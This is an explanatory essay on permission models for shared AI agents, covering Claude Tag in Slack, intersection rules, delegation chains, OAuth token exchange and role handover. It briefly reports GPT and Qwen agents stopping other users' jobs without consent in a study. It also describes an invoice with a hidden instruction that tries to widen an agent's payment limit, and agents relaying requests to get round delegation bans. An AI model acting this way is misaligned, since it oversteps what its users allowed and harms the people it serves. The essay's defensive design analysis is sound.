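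Suppose Eli asks Claude, in the finance channel, to check a figure in the company's data warehouse:

1. Claude starts work in a sandbox, an isolated environment for that thread, which does not contain the warehouse's password or key.
2. The request to the warehouse passes through a network boundary called Agent Proxy, which checks it against the administrator's rules.
3. If the rules allow the request, Agent Proxy attaches the credential that applies in that channel.
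4. The warehouse answers, and Claude posts the result in the thread.

Eli's own access to the warehouse doesn't affect what the agent can do there. Anthropic says, "What Claude can do never changes based on who asked." In June the company gave the example of a channel member who has no direct access to a code repository but can ask Claude to read it, provided the channel's settings allow it. Tenable's *Understanding Claude Tag’s access model in Slack* (2026) points out that Slack's own GitHub integration instead uses each person's GitHub login, so it can access only what that person can.

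Administrators group credentials, repositories and tools into bundles, and attach these to the whole Slack installation, a workspace or a single channel. Anthropic explains that a channel gets the combined access from all three levels, so removing a bundle from the finance channel leaves whatever the workspace supplies. If two bundles have credentials for the same service, Claude uses the credentials from the narrowest level. An administrator can therefore give a general channel a read-only key to the data warehouse and the data team's private channel a key that allows writing.

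Channel membership now controls access to other systems as well as to conversations. In most Slack workspaces, anyone can join a public channel and use the access attached to it. A company can attach a bundle of access to every channel whose name starts with `inc-`, and Claude then joins each new public incident channel automatically. This is convenient in an outage, but anyone who can rename a channel can give it the incident bundle by adding that prefix. Bob could also direct the agent from an incident channel on the Sunday before his on-call week begins, because he can join the channel without being on call.

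Companies on the Enterprise plan can limit who may use Claude. In a thread that someone else started, Claude can read a restricted member's replies as context but does not act on them. Anthropic turns Claude off by default in channels that include Slack guests, such as contractors. If an administrator chooses the "Channel only" setting, Claude answers guests but loses the access it inherits from the workspace. This setting resembles the every-member rule but is cruder, because it does not check what each guest may see and leaves anything attached directly to the channel available to them.

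One-to-one direct messages use the requester rule, so they run on the user's own claude.ai account with that person's connected tools. In July, direct messages were the only place where Claude Tag used personal connections, but by December people could also use them in channels. If Dana asks Claude in a channel to find a free half hour in her calendar, Claude shows her a prompt that only she can see. If she agrees, Claude reads the calendar with her permissions and records the work under her name. When Eli asks for something in the same thread, Claude uses the channel's access, never Dana's.

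A request in a channel can therefore use the requester's own access for one part and the channel's access for another. In terms of the sets above, this is closer to the union $P(u) \cup A$ than to the intersection. It resembles Tymshare's switching of hats, with a person's consent added. It also weakens one of Anthropic's original arguments for separate accounts, that no one could ever reach another person's private documents through a shared channel. Dana can review each result before Claude posts it, and an automatic check holds back results that look sensitive. But Anthropic warns that the check does not consider whether other people in the channel have the same access as the requester.

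### Has the planned check shipped?

In June, Anthropic announced that it would add an "identity-aware overlay" for organisations with complicated clearance rules. The overlay would apply the intersection rule, so Claude would act only when both the channel's settings and the requester's permissions allowed it. Tenable describes the overlay as an optional layer that would not replace the agent's own identity.

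The overlay had apparently not shipped by early December 2026. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) record Claude Tag's launch on 23 June but contain no entry for the overlay up to 12 November. They mention "additional access controls" for Enterprise customers that month, but Anthropic's *Claude.ai Documentation* index from later in November lists no page about the overlay. The clearest evidence is in the current user instructions, according to which Claude can still read and summarise a document for a requester whose account cannot open it, if the channel's shared connection can.

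Customers would find it hard to build the check themselves. Claude can identify itself to a company's own gateway, a server that screens requests, with a signed token. Anthropic specifies that this token contains nothing about the person behind the request, nor any groups or roles, so a gateway that receives only the token cannot distinguish Dana's request from Eli's. For requests from Slack, the token does include the channel's ID, so a company could look up the channel's members and allow only what all of them may see. The every-member rule would therefore be easier to enforce than intersection.

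Having a shared agent use its own permissions still has advantages. Claude's work does not depend on who is logged in, and everyone in a channel gets the same result. Tenable adds that people cannot bring their own privileges to the shared agent, so it writes only in places an administrator chose. This approach is reasonable when everyone in a channel should have the same access. It is a poor fit for a finance team with one controller and one new analyst, unless the company removes everything the analyst shouldn't reach from the channel.

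### Intersection at Red Hat, two tracks at Microsoft

Red Hat, an enterprise software company, has built a demonstration of the intersection rule. A policy engine outside the agents allows access only to departments that both the user and the agent may access. The agents hold no tokens and check no permissions, so an agent that misunderstands its instructions cannot grant itself more access.

One user in the demonstration has access to Finance and Admin and can open three of five documents: one from each of those departments and a public summary. When the user works through a summarising agent that has access to Finance and Engineering, they can open only the Finance document and the public summary, because Finance is the only department they share with the agent. Another agent has access to every department, but it cannot show this user the HR guidelines because the user has no HR access.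 Each request carries a record of the user and any agents in between, and the policy engine allows only the access they all share.

The design denies every request that has no user behind it. Red Hat presents this as a safety property, and it probably is one for a document summariser. But the same rule would stop the accounts-payable agent from processing an invoice that arrives overnight, and the incident agent from responding to an alert before anyone wakes up.

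Microsoft's *Dual-Track Agent Identity* (2026), an April draft connected to an experimental agent called Entrabot, divides agents into two tracks. On the lightweight track, an agent uses the token of the person it helps and gets that person's permissions, minus anything they rule out at the start, such as destructive changes. A gateway enforces these limits. On the governed track, an agent has its own account in the company directory, its own audit trail and explicitly granted permissions.

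Microsoft's planners agreed that an agent on the lightweight track may communicate only with its owner. An agent that chats with several people needs its own account, because using Maya's access in a conversation with others creates security risks. For Dana and Eli, this means the agent's own permissions apply again, so Eli can ask about contracts. The draft includes no check of the requester's permissions for shared agents.

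Separate accounts alone would not have been enough. Microsoft's *Augmenting Delegated Tokens for AI Agent Identity in Teams* (2026) argues that an agent with its own account may have no access to Maya's calendar or mailbox, which a personal helper needs. Setting up an account for Teams and email also took 10 to 15 minutes, and one manager had eight agent sessions running at once. If every employee at a company of 300,000 ran that many, the company would need over two million directory entries, but the default limit was 300,000.

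With plain borrowed tokens, the logs attributed everything the agent did to Maya. Microsoft proposed that its identity service add a signed mark to the token to identify the session as an agent's. Investigators could then distinguish what Maya did from what an agent did with her access, and administrators could end the agent's session without logging her out. Both documents are now historical. The later implementation kept the user's token and the agent's own account as separate modes and added a third for bots.

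### The engineer with no standing access

Many companies deliberately give engineers no standing access to live servers, which looks like a serious objection to the intersection rule. Suppose Alice can ordinarily only read dashboards, while the incident agent can read logs and restart servers. Their permissions don't overlap, so under the rule the agent is useless to her when she is supposed to fix an outage.

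The objection counts only the permissions that Alice always has, but this week she can also activate the OnCall role. Let $S(u)$ be a person's standing permissions and $P(r)$ those of the active role. The rule should be

$$(S(u) \cup P(r)) \cap A$$

If the OnCall role grants permission to read logs and restart servers, Alice can do both through the agent while she holds the role. When the role passes to Bob on Monday, the same request fails for her and succeeds for him. Under the agent's-own rule, both could restart servers in either week. Intersection therefore suits a rotating role particularly well, provided the system checks the current rota on each request.

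When an alert fires at three in the morning, there may be no requester whose permissions can be checked. The company can use the role's permissions in place of the requester's and give the agent $P(\text{OnCall}) \cap A$. The agent can then restart a server while Alice is asleep, but it can do only what the on-call engineer could order. Red Hat's policy requires a user, so it would have to change to allow this.

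A stronger objection is that a company may want its engineers to do something only through the agent. Suppose the agent's restart tool first confirms that a second server is healthy. If OnCall includes the ordinary permission to restart servers, Alice can bypass the safeguard by logging in directly. If it doesn't, intersection blocks her from restarting them through the agent. Tymshare similarly wanted users to contribute to the statistics file without being able to write to it directly.

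The company can solve this by defining "restart through the agent" as a separate permission. OnCall has that permission, the server accepts restarts only from the agent's account, and the restart tool checks that the requester has the OnCall role. Similarly, Dana could have permission to ask for agreed prices, such as Harlow's, without being able to read contracts, but the tool would then have to return only the price. Giving the agent the whole contract and trusting it to reveal only the price would protect the contract much less.

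### One shared agent or one for each person

A company could avoid some of these problems by giving Dana and Eli separate agents. Each agent would serve one person, so there would be less doubt about whose permissions apply. But separate agents may coordinate badly when they depend on the same budget or calendar.

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested this in 77 simulated scenarios with up to five models. Each user wanted something different, and there was not enough of a shared resource to satisfy everyone separately. In one environment, 4 to 16 researchers competed for an overnight computing budget. In another, four programmers needed their code tested and merged before a deadline. The others involved urgent appointments at a full clinic, and group orders and bookings. The study compared a coordinator, one agent serving everybody, with teams in which each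 person had a separate agent. The agents could message each other in some teams but not in others.

The table gives average results for two Anthropic models, with teams that could exchange messages. The first two rows show value as a percentage of the best possible plan's value. The clinic row shows how often the clinic both gave the urgent patient an appointment in time and rebooked the patient who had to move.

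| Environment | Coordinator, Opus 5 | Team, Opus 5 | Coordinator, Sonnet 5 | Team, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code merging | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured one user's specific request about twice as often as the teams did. Teams without direct messages reached only 7% there and 2% on the computing budget. At the clinic, where agents could read shared patient notes, Opus 5 did better without direct messages than with them.

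Much of the gap came from agents failing to act or acting too early. In the computing budget environment, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the group bookings, agents often committed before receiving a colleague's message. Stricter booking instructions raised the clinic teams to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5, well above their coordinators. Separate agents therefore do not necessarily do worse, but the teams needed instructions suited to each environment.

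The experiments did not compare the four permission rules. The scores measured how well the group did, so a coordinator could score highly even if it revealed one user's information to another. The users in the experiments also had competing aims, whereas Dana and Eli work for one team and may have less to negotiate.

Some of the results bear on who should hold a permission. Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent to the computing-budget teams. In one version only the lead could change jobs, and in another it could only advise. Both did better than teams with no lead, so the improvement did not require giving the lead sole control. In the group bookings, the timing of the order mattered more than which agent was allowed to complete it. When the experimenters reran Opus 5's failed attempts without changes, 45.5% honoured the request. The figure was 47.4% when only a lead could complete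 the order, and 73.1% when the order was blocked until the agent had read its messages.

The computing-budget system also let any agent stop another user's jobs. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank them without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run on average, while Opus 5 never did. Checking that the requester owned the job would have prevented this, but it might also have lowered the group's score, because runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it.

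A company can use one agent to coordinate requests without giving everyone the agent's full access. The agent can collect Dana's and Eli's requests and decide their order, while the payment system applies the intersection rule to each action. This protects the ledger and the contracts but not the requests themselves, which the agent sees together. If Dana's request mentions a confidential settlement with Harlow, the agent itself has to keep that out of its reply to Eli, because permission checks on the ledger don't cover the agent's replies.

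## How does authority pass from a role to an agent and onward?

When Dana asks the accounts-payable agent to settle Harlow's account, it might pass the job to a second agent that handles Harlow's invoices, and that agent might use a third to draft the payments. The payment system then receives a request from software Dana has never dealt with. The grants that connect her to that software form a delegation chain, and the payment system has to decide whether her authority, or the finance team's, extends to the last agent in it.

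### Delegation, impersonation and assignment

If the agent uses Dana's login, the payment system cannot distinguish the agent from Dana. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, calls this impersonation. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and acts as Dana's representative, which the "speaks for" logic expresses as "$B$ for $A$".

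*Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, counts a grant as delegation only if the person who made it can withdraw it separately and others can attribute its use to whoever received it. In the report's example, a nightclub admits anyone who knows a personal code, and a member tells a friend the code. This fails the test because the member cannot shut the friend out without changing the code for both, and the club cannot tell which of them came in.

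An administrator can assign a role to an agent without any role holder delegating authority to it. If an administrator puts the agent's account in the InvoiceAgent role, the agent has that role's permissions whether or not Dana or Eli ever gives it a job. Zhang, Ahn and Chu (2003), in *A Rule-Based Framework for Role-Based Delegation and Revocation*, point out that role-based systems without delegation can grant permissions only in this way. Their example is a police department that works around the clock, where asking a security administrator to approve every piece of joint work would make quick cooperation very difficult.

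A company can combine the two, so that Dana and Eli delegate particular jobs within the limits of the agent's assigned role.

### Who may pass on a role's authority

The holder of a role does not automatically have the power to delegate it. A company could let every holder delegate the role, allow only some of them to, or leave the matter to an administrator.

*A Role-Based Delegation Model and Some Extensions* (Barka and Sandhu, 2000) proposes a model with two kinds of role member. An administrator appoints original members, who can appoint delegated members for a set time. Both kinds have the role's permissions, but only original members may delegate the role. The company also lists allowed pairs of roles in a relation called *can-delegate*. If $(a, b)$ is listed, an original member of role $a$ may delegate it to an original member of role $b$.

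Suppose the company lets on-call engineers delegate to other engineers and to approved agents. Alice asks Bob to cover for her on Saturday evening. Bob can restart servers, but as a delegated member he cannot pass the on-call role to an agent of his choice. This restriction makes sense if Alice trusts Bob to make repairs more than she trusts him to choose agents. However, if the incident agent fails and Bob wants to use a backup agent, he has to reach Alice first.

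In *Framework for Role-Based Delegation Models*, Barka and Sandhu call a delegation monotonic if Alice keeps the role's powers after delegating them. In a non-monotonic delegation, she cannot use the role while the delegation lasts, though she can still withdraw the delegation and remains responsible for what the delegate does. This would stop Alice and the incident agent from making conflicting repairs, but having to withdraw the delegation first would delay her if she needed to take over.

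The recipient may also have to agree. Barka and Sandhu warn that people can abuse delegation without consent, for example by delegating files to a colleague until the colleague's storage quota is full. *DW-RBAC* (2007), by Wainer and colleagues, extends role-based access control to delegation in workflow systems, which route tasks between people. It defines the acceptance of a delegation separately from its assertion, execution and revocation. Acceptance is useful for agents too. If Eli delegates forty invoices to an agent that lacks the access to finish them, the agent should decline, so that Eli doesn't assume someone is working on them.

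### How much and how far

A role holder may want to delegate only part of a role. Barka and Sandhu suggest marking each of its permissions as delegable or non-delegable. The company could mark payment approval as non-delegable, so no agent could get that power from Dana, however she worded her request. Zhang and colleagues use the role hierarchy instead. Eli holds AccountsPayable, so he can delegate the junior role FinanceStaff, which only lets the agent read invoices and purchase orders. This works if somebody has already defined a junior role with the right permissions.

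Barka and Sandhu left delegation over several steps out of their framework because they considered it very complicated. Zhang and colleagues included it. Their rules have the form

$$(r, cr, n) \in \textit{can\_delegate}$$

A rule $(r, cr, n)$ allows a member of role $r$, or of a role senior to it, to delegate $r$ or a junior role to anyone whose current roles satisfy the condition $cr$, as long as the chain has no more than $n$ steps. Under the rule (AccountsPayable, ApprovedAgent, 2), Eli can delegate AccountsPayable to an approved agent, which can delegate it to another approved agent, but the second agent cannot delegate it further. If $n$ were 1, the first agent could not delegate the role either.

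In both pairs of models, users are people, and a delegate becomes a member of the role. This is risky for a shared agent. If Dana delegates Controller to it and Eli delegates AccountsPayable, the agent holds two roles that separation of duties should keep apart. Zhang and colleagues therefore require the system to check such constraints whenever someone delegates.

Bucci and colleagues argue that bans on onward delegation make systems less secure. An agent that may not delegate can easily share its password with a second agent or relay the second agent's requests, and in both cases the log shows only the first agent. They would let people state a preference against onward delegation instead of enforcing a ban. Their objection is strong when agents hold their own passwords, but weaker when a gateway outside the agent attaches the credential, as in Claude Tag, because the agent has nothing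 to share. The agent could still relay requests, so a company that limits how many times authority can be passed on should set the limit high enough for the work.

### Token exchange, step by step

OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard for giving software limited access to a service without sharing a password. An authorisation server issues tokens, and the service checks them. Token exchange lets software trade one token for another. In this example, the first agent is `ap-agent`, `harlow-agent` handles Harlow's invoices, and `draft-agent` drafts payments.

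1. Dana signs in, and `ap-agent` receives a token with Dana as its subject. A claim called `may_act` can state that `ap-agent` may act for her.
2. `ap-agent` sends this to the authorisation server as the subject token, with its own token as the actor token. It can also name the service it wants to use and the scope, a list of the access it wants.
3. The server checks both tokens against the company's policy and issues a new token, with Dana as subject and `ap-agent` as actor.
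4. `ap-agent` calls `harlow-agent` and passes on the new token. `harlow-agent` exchanges it in the same way, with its own token as the actor token.
5. `harlow-agent` calls `draft-agent`, which makes the last exchange and sends the result to the payment system.

The final token might contain:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "payment-system",
  "exp": 1796472000,
  "scope": "draft-payment",
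  "sub": "dana",
  "act": {
    "sub": "draft-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "harlow-agent",
      "act": {
        "sub": "ap-agent"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The first three lines give the issuer, the service that should accept the token, and the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970. The top-level `sub` identifies Dana as the subject. The outermost `act` identifies the current actor, and each `act` nested inside it identifies an earlier one, so the first agent in the chain is in the innermost `act`.

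The actor token in step 2 is optional. Jones and colleagues explain that a request with only a subject token cannot produce delegation, so the new token lets the agent impersonate Dana. Even when the agent sends both tokens, the server's policy determines whether the new token names both parties.

Under the standard, the payment system must consider only the top-level claims and the current actor when deciding whether to allow a request. Earlier actors in the chain are "informational only". The payment system can therefore refuse a request because of Dana or `draft-agent`, but not because `harlow-agent` handled it earlier. Red Hat's demonstration instead allows only the access that the user and every agent in between share. A company using standard tokens can apply Red Hat's rule at the authorisation server, which can compare permissions at each exchange.

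Token exchange also does not automatically narrow the grant. Jones and colleagues suggest limiting scope and lifetime to reduce abuse, but don't require it. In both examples in the standard's appendix, the new token has the same scope as the old one, and in the delegation example it expires 59 minutes later.

### Narrowing the grant at each step

Attenuation is the rule that each step in a chain may only narrow the grant. If $G_i$ is the access granted at step $i$, then

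$$G_3 \subseteq G_2 \subseteq G_1$$

Suppose Dana lets `ap-agent` draft payments of up to $10,000 each. `ap-agent` gives `harlow-agent` a limit of $2,000, and `harlow-agent` gives `draft-agent` a limit of $500. `draft-agent` can then prepare a payment of $450 but not one of $600. If `harlow-agent` tries to give `draft-agent` a limit of $5,000, perhaps because an invoice contained a hidden instruction, the authorisation server should refuse the request or reduce the limit to $2,000.

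The payment system cannot reconstruct these limits from the token above, because the standard allows only identity information in the nested `act` claims. The server therefore has to enforce the limit at each exchange and write the final $500 limit at the top level of the token, in a scope or claim that the company defines. Zhou and Zhang describe newer designs that use cryptography to stop onward delegation from widening a grant. In some, a model chooses the narrower scope. Cryptography can then ensure that the new grant is no wider than the old one, but not that it suits the task.

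One grant can be narrower than another in some respects and broader in others. A grant to pay any supplier up to $500 has a lower limit than a grant to pay Harlow up to $2,000, but it covers more suppliers. Each allows payments that the other doesn't, so an agent with only one should not be able to issue the other. The company has to compare grants on every dimension it cares about, including the amount, the supplier and the expiry time.

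Attenuation also doesn't limit total spending. `draft-agent` could prepare twenty-one payments of $500, totalling $10,500, without breaking its limit. Making Dana's $10,000 a total budget would not be enough, because `ap-agent` could give $2,000 each to six agents. Each grant would be narrower than `ap-agent`'s own, but together they would come to $12,000. The payment system needs a running total that all the agents share. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, Bounded Agents, that keeps such budgets, but its guarantee assumes that it admits actions one at a time. Otherwise, two agents could check the same remaining balance and both spend it.

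An agent can also narrow its own grant, which Bucci and colleagues recommend as a defence against the confused deputy problem. Before `ap-agent` opens an email from Harlow, it could exchange its general drafting access for permission to draft payments only to Harlow's recorded account. This would protect the company just as a capability for that account would.

### Dana or the finance team as the subject

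The example token names Dana as its subject, so the grant depends on her account and should end when the company closes that account. If the company named the finance team as the subject instead, the grant could continue after Dana's account closes. But the token would no longer show whether Dana or Eli made a request, so the payment system could not stop either of them from approving a payment they had requested themselves.

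The company can carry both names in several ways. In the table, "top-level claim" means an extra field beside `sub`.

| Subject | Where the other name goes | Does the grant depend on Dana's account? | Can the payment system use the requester's name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | nowhere | yes | yes |
| Finance team | nowhere | no | no |
| Finance team | Dana is the earliest actor | no | only in the log |
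| Dana | team in a top-level claim | yes | yes |
| Finance team | Dana in a top-level claim | no | yes |

Dana acts for the finance team and the agents act for her, so making her the earliest actor reflects these relationships well. But under the standard's rule about earlier actors, the payment system then cannot use her name to enforce separation of duties.

A top-level claim avoids this problem. CAIPE's `active_team` claim works like the fourth row, which suits a request that should end when Dana's access does. The last row is better for the team's continuing work. The server still has to check that Dana belongs to the team and take her name from her login. Other companies' systems may ignore the extra claim unless everyone agrees on what it means.

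Two drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the OAuth standards, would make chains easier to share. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, observes that existing standards have no consistent way to represent delegated actors across token types or to classify what kind of entity an actor is. With such a classification, the payment system could recognise that `draft-agent` is software and Dana is a person. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, propose six formats for the chain, which can be declared or verified and can disclose all the actors, some of them or only the current one.

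Neither draft is a standard yet. They also focus on actors, so a company would probably still need its own convention for naming the role.

### Storing delegation outside the token

A token's contents stay fixed after the server issues it. For this reason, Ibrahim and Li propose storing delegations as relationships in a graph and checking them at each request. They distinguish six types:

- Full delegation lets the agent act for someone without constraints.
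- Scoped delegation covers only some actions or resources.
- Conditional delegation applies only in certain circumstances, such as inside the company's network.
- Depth-bounded delegation limits onward steps to $K$. Here $K = 0$ forbids onward delegation, which Zhang and colleagues express as $n = 1$.
- Temporal delegation is valid only for a set time.
- Group delegation needs several people's authorisation, such as two out of three.

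Their framework adds these delegations to a company's existing access rules without changing what people can do. Let $H(r, o)$ be the people who have permission $r$ on resource $o$. Ibrahim and Li prove that if agent $a$ receives the permission, there is a person $u$ such that

$$u \in H(r,o) \;\land\; u \leadsto^{+} a \;\land\; \text{Scoped}(a,o)$$

In words, $u$ has the permission, a chain of currently valid delegations leads from $u$ to the agent, and the agent has an active session in a part of the organisation that covers the resource. Every chain must start with a person, so the finance team cannot start one, but Dana can have the permission because she belongs to the team.

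The theorem requires *some* authorised person, who need not be the person making the request. Suppose Dana and Eli have both delegated to one agent, and only Dana may read contracts. The basic design checks the agent and the contract but not the requester, so Dana's delegation can let the agent open a contract for Eli. A company with a shared agent would need to check the requester too.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee attenuation. Ibrahim and Li describe an agent that reads a document containing an instruction to change the company's code. The system blocks the change because the agent's delegation covers only reading. But the basic design records that Dana delegated to an agent, not which of her permissions she meant to include. If she can read and edit a folder but wants the agent only to read it, the agent could still qualify to edit it. The company has to prevent this with conditions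 or separate scopes, and Ibrahim and Li leave it to each field of use to define which grants are broader than others.

Ibrahim and Li tested the framework's speed with OpenFGA on thirteen artificial datasets modelled on Google Drive and Slack. On the largest, which had 1,000 users, 500 agents and about 786,000 relationships, the median check took just under seven milliseconds, 1.3 times as long as without the framework. The mean was 2.2 times as long, so some checks were much slower. Each run had 1,000 operations. In the runs with the framework, a fifth of these added new delegations and sessions, which is realistic for agents that come and go. These results suggest that a company could check delegations at every request without too much delay. The tests did not include working agents, so they do not show whether people would delegate the right access.

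### When every link is valid

A valid chain proves who granted what to whom, but the final payment can still be a mistake. Suppose `draft-agent` prepares a $450 payment for an invoice that the company already paid last month. Dana was allowed to start the job, each agent had a valid grant, and the amount is below the limit. To catch the mistake, the payment system has to check the invoice records as well as the chain.

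Misunderstandings are harder to catch. When Dana asked `ap-agent` to settle Harlow's account, she may have wanted it to resolve some disputed charges. Suppose `ap-agent` instead tells `harlow-agent` to pay the open invoices, and `harlow-agent` tells `draft-agent` to prepare six payments. The company then pays the charges Dana meant to dispute, even though nobody exceeded their authority.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that this danger grows with the length of the chain. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on organisations, where it means the range of instructions a subordinate carries out without much thought. Current AI systems comply with most requests that don't trigger a safety rule, so a small misunderstanding can pass through several agents without any of them questioning it. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to recognise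 ambiguous requests and question whoever delegated the task, or ask a person to check.

Bucci and colleagues warn, though, that people start to approve requests without reading them if agents ask too often. Questions are most useful before an action that is hard to undo. For Harlow's account, that means before the company sends the money, since it can delete a bad draft. The payment system could also attach Dana's original message to each draft, so the approver can see that she asked the agent to settle an account, not to pay six invoices.

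## What happens to the agent when the role changes hands?

Suppose Dana resigns as controller and leaves on a Friday. On Monday the accounts-payable agent still has access to invoices, the instructions she gave it, its notes on suppliers, an unfinished dispute with one of them, and several payments scheduled for the end of the month. The company has to decide which of these should end when Dana leaves and which belong to the finance team.

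### Four events

A change of controller involves two events, Dana's departure and the arrival of her successor, Rosa, and weeks may pass between them. The company can also change what a controller may do while the same person stays in the job, or it can abolish the role or merge it with another.

| | Dana leaves | Rosa arrives | The role's powers change | The role ends or merges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
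| Permissions | End those drawn from Dana, keep the agent's own | No change to the agent's own | Remove lost powers at once, approve new ones separately | Revoke, or grant afresh for the new role |
| Standing instructions | Mark for review | Rosa confirms, changes or cancels | Recheck against the new powers | Cancel, unless the new role adopts them |
| Memory | Keep business facts, remove personal ones | Show Rosa the team's notes | Close off what the role may no longer see | Archive |
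| Scheduled tasks | Hold those that are hard to undo | Rosa releases or cancels them | Hold those outside the new powers | Cancel, or assign to a named person |
| Half-finished work | Bring to a safe stopping point | Rosa takes it over | Continue only within the new powers | Finish or hand over before shutdown |

When Dana leaves, somebody first has to know which agents she set up. SC Media's *The hidden identity challenge of agentic AI* suggests also asking whether a leaver's agents are still running and whether they should be. The company then has to separate Dana's access from the agent's. The access the agent uses on her behalf, which Microsoft calls delegated permissions, should end with her account, but the agent needs its own permissions to keep processing invoices. Shared credentials make this harder. Help Net Security's *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?* (2026) points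 out that an agent may share a token with other automated programs, and that nobody can then tell which of its permissions the company can safely remove.

The agent's memory also mixes official and personal material. The name of Harlow's billing contact belongs to the finance team, but a remark Dana made about her health does not. A note such as "Dana wants Harlow paid first" acts as a standing instruction, and if Rosa reviews only the agent's list of rules, it may keep affecting payments without her knowledge.

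When Rosa takes over the role from Dana, the agent's own permissions should not change. She needs a list of the agent's instructions and open tasks, showing who gave each one, when and why. Without the reasons, she can't tell a rule that prevents fraud from one that merely suited Dana.

Changes to a role's powers can affect work that is already under way. If the company lowers the controller's limit to $50,000, the agent should hold an $80,000 payment that Dana approved the week before and ask what to do, because the company may already owe the money. When an agent gains new powers, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends a fresh approval. Its example is an agent that was approved to read a calendar and later gains access to email, files or payments, so it can do more although nobody has changed its code.

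Abolishing the role takes the most preparation. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Guy Bourgault of the services company Concentrix recommends auditing the agent's last 60 days of activity, then deactivating it without removing it, so that the company can restore it quickly. A 60-day audit is too short for a finance agent because it could miss a quarterly tax payment. The audit also has to look for other systems that depend on the agent. Help Net Security gives the example of an agent that keeps a customer record current for a renewal system, which reads the record every Monday. After the company deletes the agent, the renewal system sends a quote based on old information.

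Someone may also challenge the agent's decisions years later. A copy of its final configuration shows only how it worked on its last day, so Help Net Security recommends recording, for each decision, the model and prompt version, data, tools and policy in use when the agent made it.

Any of these events can interrupt work. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for running agents, requires revocation to stop new delegated work and to define what happens to operations in progress. The agent needs to identify which work it can drop. It can abandon a half-written email to Harlow, but if it has already sent a payment to the bank, it should check whether the bank has processed the payment before anyone cancels or repeats it.

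### A principal's death and a controller's departure

The law distinguishes between the death of a principal and the departure of someone who gave orders on the principal's behalf. Under the American Law Institute's rules, an individual principal's death ends a human agent's actual authority only once the agent has notice of it. An older common-law rule was harsher. *Revocation Of Broker's Authority*, part of an old treatise, reports that a Vermont bank paid money to a man's agent without knowing that the man had died, and the administrator of the dead man's estate still recovered the money.

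If Dana had a personal agent to pay her household bills, its authority should likewise end when she dies, but the software might keep running. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a work of design fiction, starts from the observation that an AI agent on a blockchain continues to operate after its owner dies.

The accounts-payable agent is different because it works for the company. The American Law Institute's list of events that end an agent's authority includes the end of an organisation, but not a change of officers. A human clerk would keep working for the company whether Dana had resigned or died, and the agent should too.

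If the company begins to close down, the clerk's actual authority ends, except as other law provides. The rule for organisations doesn't include the notice requirement that applies when an individual dies. The company should therefore suspend the agent's payments as soon as the process begins, and whoever takes charge can restart any the law allows.

Dana's old instructions may expire even if nobody cancels them. A human agent's authority ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree to the act. If Dana told a clerk to pay Harlow quickly to earn a discount, and Harlow has since withdrawn the discount, a sensible clerk would stop and ask.

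Meanwhile, suppliers may continue to treat Dana as the controller. Under the American Law Institute's rules, her apparent authority lasts as long as they can reasonably believe she still has actual authority. Suppose Dana phones Harlow a week after leaving and agrees to settle a disputed bill for $9,000. Harlow has dealt with her for years and nobody has told it she left, so the company may have to honour the settlement. *Termination Of Agent's Authority*, part of an old treatise on contracts, explains that to prevent this, the company should directly notify everyone who has dealt with the agent and publish a general notice for others who might be misled.

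If Dana emailed the accounts-payable agent on Monday, after her departure, apparent authority would not let her instruct it, because the agent can check the staff directory before acting. A human clerk who had not heard that she had left might reasonably follow the email, since revocation takes effect only on notice.

### Three policies for inherited instructions

A company can let a former role holder's instructions lapse, keep them until somebody changes them, or keep them only if the successor confirms them. The best choice depends on what each instruction does.

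For example, Alice is due to hand over to Bob when her shift ends at 9:00 on Monday, during an outage. At 8:40, she tells the incident agent to keep sending customers to the backup server, leave the main database running while she copies data from it, and undo last night's software update at 9:30.

If her instructions lapse at nine, the agent may send customers back to the failing database, then restart it and ruin the copy. This would prolong the outage and perhaps lose data. If her instructions stay in force until Bob changes them, the customers and the copy are safe, but the agent undoes the update at 9:30. By then Bob may have found that the update wasn't the cause and started a different repair, and the two repairs could interfere with each other.

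Requiring Bob's confirmation avoids both errors only if the agent behaves sensibly while it waits. It can't simply suspend every instruction, because suspending the one *not* to restart the database would leave the agent free to restart it. It should therefore keep customers on the backup server, leave the database alone, hold the 9:30 task and show Bob all three instructions at nine. If the update did cause the outage and Bob doesn't answer, customers will wait longer for the repair, so the company needs a deputy who can decide.

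The agent normally schedules payments for thirty days after the invoice. Two years ago, Dana told it to prepare Harlow's invoices for payment as soon as they arrived, because Harlow offered a 2% discount for paying within ten days.

If the rule lapses when Dana leaves, the company misses a $200 discount on a $10,000 invoice, and Rosa can restore the rule once somebody notices. If the rule persists, the company may keep paying early long after the discount has ended. This error is harder to spot because every payment goes to a real supplier for a real invoice. The rule would also stay in force if Dana had made it for a bad reason, such as doing Harlow a favour. Asking Rosa to confirm the rule gives her a chance to catch both problems, but it takes her time. If she inherits 140 rules in her first week, she may confirm them all without reading them, and the company's records will wrongly show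 that she reviewed them.

The best argument for letting instructions persist is that they came from the role, which still exists. A company is still bound by a contract after the person who signed it leaves, and it could hardly function if every internal rule lapsed when its author left. Losing instructions this way would be especially disruptive for the on-call role, which changes hands every week.

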